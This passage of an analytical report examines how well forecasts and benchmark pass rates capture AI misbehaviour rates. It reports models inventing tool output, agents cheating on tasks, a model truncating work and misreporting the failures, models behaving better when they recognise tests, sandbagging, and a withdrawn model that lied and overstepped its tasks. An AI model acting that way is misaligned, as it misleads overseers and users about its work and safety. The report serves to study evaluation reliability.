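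Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, using another model as the grader. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

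### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing method, which uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The comparison covered three changes of model and the nine content categories for which both methods were available. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

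These percentages come from 13 cases, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the difficult prompts 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model produced any extremist content on those prompts and they therefore could not predict a change in either direction. In the remaining ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. If small changes count as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation did better on every count, but comparing 92% with 54% makes the difference look larger and more certain than it is.

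Forecasts of the actual rates correlated strongly with the rates after release, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs, one for each category and release. A logarithmic scale suits data in which some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others. But a high correlation mostly requires telling common behaviours from rare ones, and forecasts that were always ten times too low would still have a correlation of 1. The typical error is more informative for setting a ceiling. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

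A forecast that takes much less work is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but it did not. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

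| Behaviour | Simulation | Unchanged from GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The score measures how improbable the observed number of incidents would be if the forecast were correct, so common behaviours influence it most. The simulation gained a lot by predicting that lying about tools would triple, but lost slightly more by predicting that fabricated facts would fall by half when they rose. It beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Developers care most about the large changes, but cannot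 know before release which categories those will be.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. They still find that the simulation has an advantage over rates estimated from the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047), but say this result no longer counts as confirmation.

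The simulation's prediction was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this about 21 times as often as predicted. If OpenAI had set a ceiling of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed easily in simulation, even though its actual rate was more than three times that limit.

A safety margin is the usual remedy for uncertain estimates. If OpenAI had promised that no behaviour would occur more than twice as often as the simulation predicted, the promise would have failed for GPT-5.4 in five of the 20 categories. A promise of at most twice GPT-5.2's rate would also have failed in five. A confidence level does not cover these errors, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

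### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 answer two sets of conversation openings, one recorded with GPT-5.2 and one with GPT-5.4. Only the openings differ between the two tests, so a difference between their results comes from the openings. When the openings come from GPT-5.4's own conversations, a difference between the simulated and real rates comes from the simulation.

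The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main reason was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so improving the simulation alone may make some forecasts worse.

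This supports the premise that weights are stable fairly well. Using openings from December and January in place of openings from March, with a different model answering, changed no estimate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But the evidence covers one product over a few months, with closely related models. Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to a model that offers users substantially new abilities.

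The conversations also represent only part of OpenAI's business. The sample comes from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy for their staff, as well as traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and from the API, through which other companies build the model into their own products. The study therefore provides no failure rate for a hospital's patient helpline that uses the API, for example. OpenAI has separately simulated its own employees' coding work, which requires imitating the tools as well as the conversation, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of that type.

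### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders cannot repeat this procedure because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll tried it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use.

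The average error was about a factor of three, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65. There were good reasons to expect worse results. The conversations are two to three years old, the users knew that others would read them, and about two thirds of the sample have no more than two user messages. In 3% of them, the user only says hello. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on these old conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although no model had done this when people wrote them. Errors were much larger for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks.

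Williams and colleagues compared public and private conversations directly for three of the models. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64% of comparisons, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, only slightly better than chance.

An outsider could use estimates like these to notice that a company's published rate is wrong by a factor of 50. Checking whether a model stays under a ceiling is harder, because allowing for an 11-fold error would require a measured rate 11 times lower than the ceiling. Few models would pass if the ceiling were close to their real rate. OpenAI also ran the models for this comparison with its full set of product safeguards, which an outsider may be unable to reproduce.

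Unlike private traffic, WildChat doesn't change, so a requirement could name it as the reference distribution and everyone would test against the same inputs. The results would be precise, but they would only cover what volunteers typed in 2023 and 2024.

### When use changes

The mix of inputs changes over time in real use, and a different mix gives a different failure rate, as with Wiesbrock's cats and dogs. An unchanged model can therefore meet a ceiling on that rate one month and exceed it the next.

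Williams and colleagues found movements of this kind in ChatGPT when they measured weekly rates of misbehaviour while the same model was in use. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more between weeks than it changed from one model to the next. A new model made the larger difference only in the categories that changed most. Changing users may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also adjusted the model's standing instructions during these periods. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in one week depends on more than the model, so a ceiling on that rate needs a stated measurement period.

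A long period covers seasonal changes, such as school holidays, while data from a short, recent period is closer to the inputs the next model will receive. Williams and colleagues used long periods and later concluded that more recent conversations might have worked better.

If only the mix of known uses changes, testers can reweight separate estimates for each kind of request, as Herd and colleagues propose for driving situations. New uses are harder, since the old conversations contain no examples to reweight. Let *r* be the failure rate on the old kinds of request, *s* the share of requests that are of a new kind, and *q* the failure rate on those. Then

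new failure rate = (1 − *s*) · *r* + *s* · *q*

The old data contain no information about *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.1% and 5% of requests are new, the overall rate could be anywhere from just under 0.1% to about 5.1%. Even a small amount of new use can therefore push the overall rate far above a strict ceiling.

A model's error rate on one kind of question may not predict its error rate on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports tests of five small models that answer only when their stated confidence is high enough. The researchers chose each model's threshold on ARC, a set of science questions, to keep the error rate on answered questions below 20%. They then applied the same thresholds to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by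 1 to 31 percentage points, and the worst was wrong on about half of the questions it answered.

Users also adapt their inputs to the model. People who find that a new model can handle long contracts will start sending them, and those who find that it refuses certain questions may rephrase them or stop asking. The reference distribution then depends on the system under test, so replacing the model changes both *f* and *D*. A pedestrian detector affects its own input distribution much less.

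Replayed conversations only partly capture this. Many openings contain the old model's earlier replies, and the user's latest message responds to those. The new model might have answered the first question so well that the user would never have sent the second. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it does not show what the user would have said next. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early trials.

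Formal guarantees assume that the input distribution stays fixed. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) develops certificates for models that check the safety of other models' replies. These certificates require that the checked model, its standing instructions, its method of generating text and the distribution of prompts all stay the same between certification and use. The developer controls the first three and can promise not to change them, but users control the distribution of prompts.

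Before releasing a model, a developer can therefore check whether it meets a ceiling on last month's conversations, but can only forecast whether it will meet the ceiling on next month's. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against conversations from the second and third weeks after release. A ceiling meant to apply for a year would need further checks throughout the year, and the developer would have to decide in advance what to do if the model failed one.

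## Benchmark pass rates used as requirements

A developer can avoid the problem of changing inputs by requiring a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The developer then specifies a pass rate, the share of items the model must pass, such as "at least 98%", instead of describing how the model should behave. Because the list stays the same while real use changes from week to week, two companies that test the same model should get about the same figure.

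Publishers of safety benchmarks encourage buyers to rely on them. The industry consortium MLCommons says one purpose of its AILuminate benchmarks is to inform purchasers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index for users and decision-makers who are choosing a model. The index combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. If a buyer writes a minimum grade or index value into a contract, that score becomes a requirement.

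### The five parts in two published tests

AILuminate Safety v1.0 tests general-purpose chat systems on 12 hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons and defamation. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language, each a single message. A group of models tuned for the purpose classifies each reply by whether it violates a written standard. MLCommons converts the share of violating replies into one of five grades.

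| Grade | Violating replies |
|---|---|
| Poor | more than 3 times as many as the reference system |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | less than 0.5 times as many |
| Excellent | under 0.1% of replies |

The second case comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the safety tests that the security company Gray Swan runs on new models. One test measures how often agents (models that act through tools over many steps) cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

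| Part of a requirement | AILuminate Safety v1.0 | Gray Swan's cheating test |
|---|---|---|
| System | A named chat system | A named model release |
| Reference distribution | None, only a list of prompts | None, only 25 scenarios |
| Failure criterion | The reply violates the written standard | The agent cheats |
| Ceiling | Relative to a reference system, except for "Excellent" | None ("lower is better") |
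| Confidence level | None in the grading scale | None beside the published rate |

Gray Swan doesn't present its figures as requirements, so a buyer would have to set the maximum acceptable rate. The missing reference distribution is a bigger problem. Giving every item the same weight turns a list of items into a distribution, but the pass rate then describes a user who picks items from the list at random, which no real user does. MLCommons designed its prompts to replicate hazardous situations, so a violation rate of 0.1% on them doesn't mean a rate of 0.1% in ordinary use. If one real request in a thousand resembled these prompts and no other requests led to violations, the rate in ordinary use would be one in a million.

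Like the pedestrian detector's 7% ceiling, the 8.0% figure does not show how the failures are distributed. A model that cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would get the same score.

AILuminate has ceilings, but four of its five grades depend on how other systems perform. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines the reference as a combination of the two best-performing open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Good" means competitive given the present state of the art. If the reference violates the standard in 2% of replies, a system with a rate of 2.5% is "Good". If MLCommons later adopted a reference with a rate of 1%, the same system would be "Fair". With a reference at 0.2%, the "Very Good" grade would disappear, because its limit would coincide with the limit for "Excellent".

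AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that MLCommons named relative grading among the benchmark's limitations at launch, along with the restriction to single exchanges and the variability of models' replies. The limit for "Excellent" is absolute, at most 11 violations in 12,000 replies, and MLCommons calls it the "current ideal goal". Pai's limit for the sign detector, by contrast, was calculated from an acceptable rate of harm, and a reader can check each step.

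### Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, which uses questionnaires to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Perception engineers rarely need the term, because they can test whether a detector finds pedestrians by showing it pictures of pedestrians. "Safety" and "reasoning" are more like personality, in that a benchmark can only measure them indirectly.

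AILuminate's safety grade, for example, covers only harm from the content of a single reply. MLCommons leaves out hazards that require a longer context or repeated interactions, such as bias. Artificial Analysis justifies its Safety Index by citing incidents in which models pursued a goal persistently and caused harmful side effects, but the index measures refusals. A model could refuse every harmful request and still delete the wrong files while carrying out a harmless one. Artificial Analysis fairly describes the index as a first step, but people reading a contract that cites a "Safety Index" may think it covers more than it does.

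The most thorough evidence on how well benchmarks handle this comes from an academic review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). It started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out articles that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. Of these, 29 experts kept 445 after reading them. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators claimed.

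About a fifth of the articles never define what they measure. Roughly half of the definitions that are given are contested, including that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offer any evidence that the benchmark is valid.

The findings on sampling matter most for a statistical requirement, because the formulas that turn test results into a bound on a failure rate all assume random draws. Of the 445 benchmarks, 12.3% rely entirely on convenience samples, meaning data that was readily available, and another 27.0% do so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks use any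 random sampling, and only 7.0% use it exclusively. Even a random sample would come from the set of tasks that the benchmark's creators defined, which may differ from what users ask.

Just 16.0% of the articles use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare results. Readers of the other 84% cannot tell from the article whether a one-point difference between two models is more than chance.

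The reviewers recorded whether each article compares its results with results from a more realistic setting, such as whether models that do well on medical exam questions also help doctors in practice. The main text reports a figure of 31.2%, but most of that consists of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged to be realistic already. Only 23 articles made an actual comparison, a figure that appears only in the appendix. A buyer would need such a comparison to treat a pass rate as a forecast of performance in practice.

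When two experts independently read the same 46 articles for the review, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release outside academic conferences, including many of the safety tests buyers see. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but they doubt that its score measures logical reasoning.

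### Equal pass rates, unequal harm

Even a perfectly valid benchmark gives a pass rate and not a risk. The expected harm from one request is

expected harm = Σ *D*(*x*) · P(*f* fails on *x*) · *s*(*x*), over all inputs *x*

where *s*(*x*) is the harm that a failure on *x* causes. A pass rate on *n* items replaces every *D*(*x*) with 1/*n* and every *s*(*x*) with 1. The first replacement ignores how often each request occurs, and the second ignores how bad each failure is.

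Pai could count missed signs as equal because the safety assessment had already classed each one as a minor failure. A missed pedestrian is far more serious and would get a much stricter limit. In both cases, engineers decide how severe each kind of error is before anyone counts errors. Items on a language benchmark have usually not been assessed this way.

Suppose that two models answer 1,000 questions about medicines and each passes 980. The harm values are invented, but the proportions are not outlandish.

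| Type of failure | Harm per failure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless question | 1 | 15 | 12 |
| Gets a minor detail wrong | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends a dangerous dose | 1,000 | 0 | 3 |
| Total harm | | 40 | 3,037 |

Both models meet a 98% requirement, but model B does about 76 times as much harm as model A. A stricter requirement would not necessarily help. A third model that failed only on the three dangerous doses would score 99.7%, well above model A, yet do 75 times as much harm.

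Separate limits for each type of failure would be an improvement, and AILuminate takes a step towards this by grading each hazard category as well as the whole system. A system with 11 violations, all about indiscriminate weapons, could be "Excellent" overall but would have a worse grade for weapons. However, AILuminate uses the same scale for weapons and defamation, so a buyer who considers one more serious has to account for that when reading the grades.

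It is hard to see how the publisher of a general benchmark could make the judgement for the buyer. A wrong dose is harmless in a novelist's draft but may kill a patient if a nurse acts on it. In a car's hazard analysis, engineers can assign a severity to a missed pedestrian because the car's designers know how the car uses the detector's output. The developer of a general-purpose model mostly does not know how people use its answers.

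### A tie on the index and a gap at work

A score that combines many benchmarks can still miss differences in how well models do real work. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has also tested whether models can do its own employees' work. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported results for six models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. On Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard for employees, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither met the full standard on any task.

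Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the method, which they first used in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The tasks, which include graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects, require the model to gather context and use tools. Benchmarks with easily marked answers often don't require this. Staff grade the output by hand against a list of the points they would use to judge a human colleague.

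*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counted only 11 tasks in that first round. If the November round was about the same size, a gap of 17 points amounts to nearly two tasks, so a different selection could have changed it considerably. The tasks also come from one small research organisation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Two serious attempts to measure valuable work therefore rank the two models differently, and a buyer would have to ask which set of tasks is more like their own work.

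This is partly because a merged index hides differences between its components. Lee separated the index for an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that required the highest overall score would have bought the model that was weaker at software engineering. For the same reason, Ulurmak and Kurban argue in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, that evaluators should report capability, robustness of behaviour and openness about governance separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

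A model's index score can also change while the model stays the same. Lee gives 164 for Fable 5.1, and Mantell and Stewart give 166, probably because Epoch recalculates the scale as new results arrive. If a contract had required at least 165, the model would have failed by Lee's figure and passed by Mantell and Stewart's.

### Rankings as a defence

Buyers often choose among several models, and for that they need only the ranking. A benchmark might exaggerate every model's failure rate tenfold and still rank the models correctly. Sheahan and Carroll found support for this idea when they extended their study of WildChat, the public collection of conversations, to other companies' models. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking with published results from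 Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight.

Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order. Moving one model up or down two places, while keeping the others in order, would produce exactly these figures. Sheahan and Carroll had not expected such close agreement from WildChat's conversations, which were old and mostly ordinary.

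They offer two explanations without choosing between them. WildChat may measure a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also applies in serious cases. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals. In that case, both tests measure general quality and neither reveals much about rare, serious misbehaviour. The second explanation has some support because the WildChat grader recorded only whether a reply contained any problem, so minor faults, which are more common, will tend to determine the ranking.

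The two tests may also agree because both show similar trends over time. If newer models do better on both, release dates alone will produce some correlation, and the correlation would be less useful to a buyer comparing two models released in the same month.

The comparison is also between two tests. Sheahan and Carroll could check rankings against real use only for five OpenAI models, and there the agreement was weaker. They ranked the models by how often each showed a particular kind of misbehaviour, and the correlation between the WildChat and real-use rankings averaged 0.57 over 18 categories. That is clearly better than chance, but a buyer who cared about one category would often get two models in the wrong order.

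Small differences between leading models make any ranking fragile. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores are so close that the test can hardly distinguish the models. A required pass rate of 98% will often fall in the range where these scores cluster.

Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough, which is what a requirement is meant to establish. In Epoch's October test, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65%. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

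## What changes when a score decides release or purchase

The weaknesses of pass rates described so far exist even if nobody tries to influence the score. When a model's release or sale depends on the score, developers have a reason to raise it, and some ways of raising it do not help the model's users.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart's own wording is more exact: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). For a benchmark, the regularity is that models with higher scores also fail less often in use. The law does not explain why this would stop being true, but at least three mechanisms can be responsible: developers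 choose the best of many noisy scores, they train a model on the test or on material close to it, or the model recognises a test and behaves differently.

### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and tests each one on 500 randomly drawn items. The average score is 90%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points

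The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant's expected score is about 92.1%. The exact binomial calculation gives 92.0%. If the developer publishes only the best variant's score, buyers will see a figure about two points higher than the true accuracy of any of the ten.

A two-point difference matters more than its size suggests when a score must meet a requirement. If a contract requires 92%, a single variant will usually fail, as it should, but a developer who tests enough variants will usually find one that passes.

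| Equal variants tested | Expected best score | Chance that at least one reaches 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 8% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 14% |
| 10 | 92.0% | 54% |
| 27 | 92.6% | 88% |

These figures assume that chance affects each variant's score independently. Variants of one model usually answer the same items and miss many of the same ones, which reduces the gain. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the best of ten gains about 1.4 points instead of 2.

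Confidence levels become less reliable in the same way. Under the zero-failure rule, a system exactly at the ceiling passes one time in twenty. If ten variants at the ceiling are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, a tester would have to give each variant only a 0.5% chance of passing. For a ceiling of 1%, that takes 528 tests without a failure per variant instead of 299. The extra testing is manageable, but the tester has to know that there were ten variants.

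On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, compare the replies of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the organisers turn the votes into a score. Singh and colleagues found that, unknown to buyers who relied on these scores in early 2025, the organisers let some developers test variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, between January and March 2025. A requirement has to name a system in a fixed version, but there was no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

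To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to a leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, and a developer could have published only the higher score. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but choosing the best of several scores inflates the result on any noisy test.

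Picking the best variant is normal development practice. If the variants really differ in performance, the winner is probably better than average, and only its score is inflated. Testing the winner once more on new test items would correct the score.

### Training on the test

Retesting on fresh items also helps when a model has seen the answers, a problem known as contamination. This can happen without bad intent, because developers train on enormous amounts of public text and code that end up including public benchmarks.

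SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, was a standard measure of coding ability until 2026. The model is given a description of a fault and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had created. Its staff used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all of them could reproduce the original programmers' fix or details of the task's exact wording.

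OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the hidden tests required details missing from the task description. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a model that solved every sound task without prior knowledge could hardly score more than 84%, and a buyer who insisted on 90% would in effect have been requiring a contaminated model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added six percentage points to its score. In one case, its written reasoning reproduced from memory a parameter in the project's later release notes that the tests required but the task did not explicitly specify.

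OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI retracted that advice too, on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The main fault this time was bad tasks, some of which reject correct fixes while others accept incomplete ones. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten of the 80.3 points came from broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

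Training on material similar to a test can be enough to raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained a model several times on the same amount of data, increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Chatbot Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. Deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data would not necessarily prevent such a gain.

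### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often work out that they are being tested, whereas a pedestrian detector can fit its test images too closely but cannot recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. They measured the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best in their family. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

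These scores are less exact than they look, because the wording of the question can change a model's result by up to 0.08. They also measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show whether it thinks about tests unprompted or acts on the thought.

The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which manipulating this awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, in different directions for different models, and a study of open-weight reasoning models that found small effects at most. An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen may help explain the disagreement. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions for correct and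 incorrect explanations.

In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes adding a blunter hint to a task that tempts models to cheat. The hint was a line saying that the environment is part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. It reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

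The same post reports cheating rates that would mislead a buyer. Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. If so, much of the threefold difference comes from how recognisable the traps are.

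More testing does not solve this. Let *a* be the share of inputs that the model takes for tests, *r*₁ its failure rate on those and *r*₂ its failure rate on the rest. Then

failure rate = *a* · *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *r*₂

A model could fail on 7% of the inputs it classifies as tests and 34% of the others, which are peralice's two rates. If it classifies 90% of test items but only 5% of real tasks as tests, its failure rate will be 9.7% in testing and 32.7% in use. It would meet a 10% ceiling in testing while failing more than three times that often in use, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. This adds a seventh premise to the six behind a perception target, that the system must fail as often on an input in a test as on the same input in use.

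A safety margin does not reliably correct the error, because the error can also be in the opposite direction, as it was for the six models Hsu and Arnesen studied.

Anthropic publishes signs that awareness of a test can influence a model's concrete choices. Its staff check for this with tools that read the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that they found such influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three other recent models. However, cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, which a tester would need to correct for it.

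Anthropic did not report the full results of one set of safety tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. It explained that the model had often said it recognised the tests, so the company did not trust its behaviour there to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a less drastic response, which is to audit for differences between tests and real use and then narrow the safety claim to what the evidence supports.

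### Where scores carry decisions

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). These reasons describe kinds of behaviour but include no failure rate or maximum acceptable rate, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether a slightly better variant would have passed.

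Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, provides for the US government to evaluate new models on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities with a classified threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participation is voluntary, and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model above the threshold before its first release to selected partners.

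Unlike a ceiling on failures, this threshold brings more scrutiny to models with high scores, so developers have an incentive to score low. A developer with the ten equal variants described above could submit the one with the lowest score, which would average about 88%. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so here it leads to unnecessary caution.

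Another government test, DualChem, leaves open what should follow from a model's score. The company Scale AI developed it with a centre at the US standards institute NIST. Its 600 chemistry questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the roughly 30 models tested were right about half the time, and the best about 67%. The article mentions no pass mark, and Scale's head of policy says the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

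Public purchasing rules that set a minimum benchmark score are hard to find. Scores influence purchases less formally, through rankings. Singh and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena as the de facto standard for comparing models and say it greatly influences the media and the industry. A developer can benefit from a high ranking even if no contract mentions it.

### Keeping the test hidden

The usual remedy in perception is to keep the verification data away from the people who train the network, as SMIRK's team did. Testers of language models increasingly do something similar. AILuminate's official prompts are private, and DualChem's questions are held out because, according to Scale, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. In July 2026, NIST announced an AI Technology Evaluation that will use "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation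 platform*).

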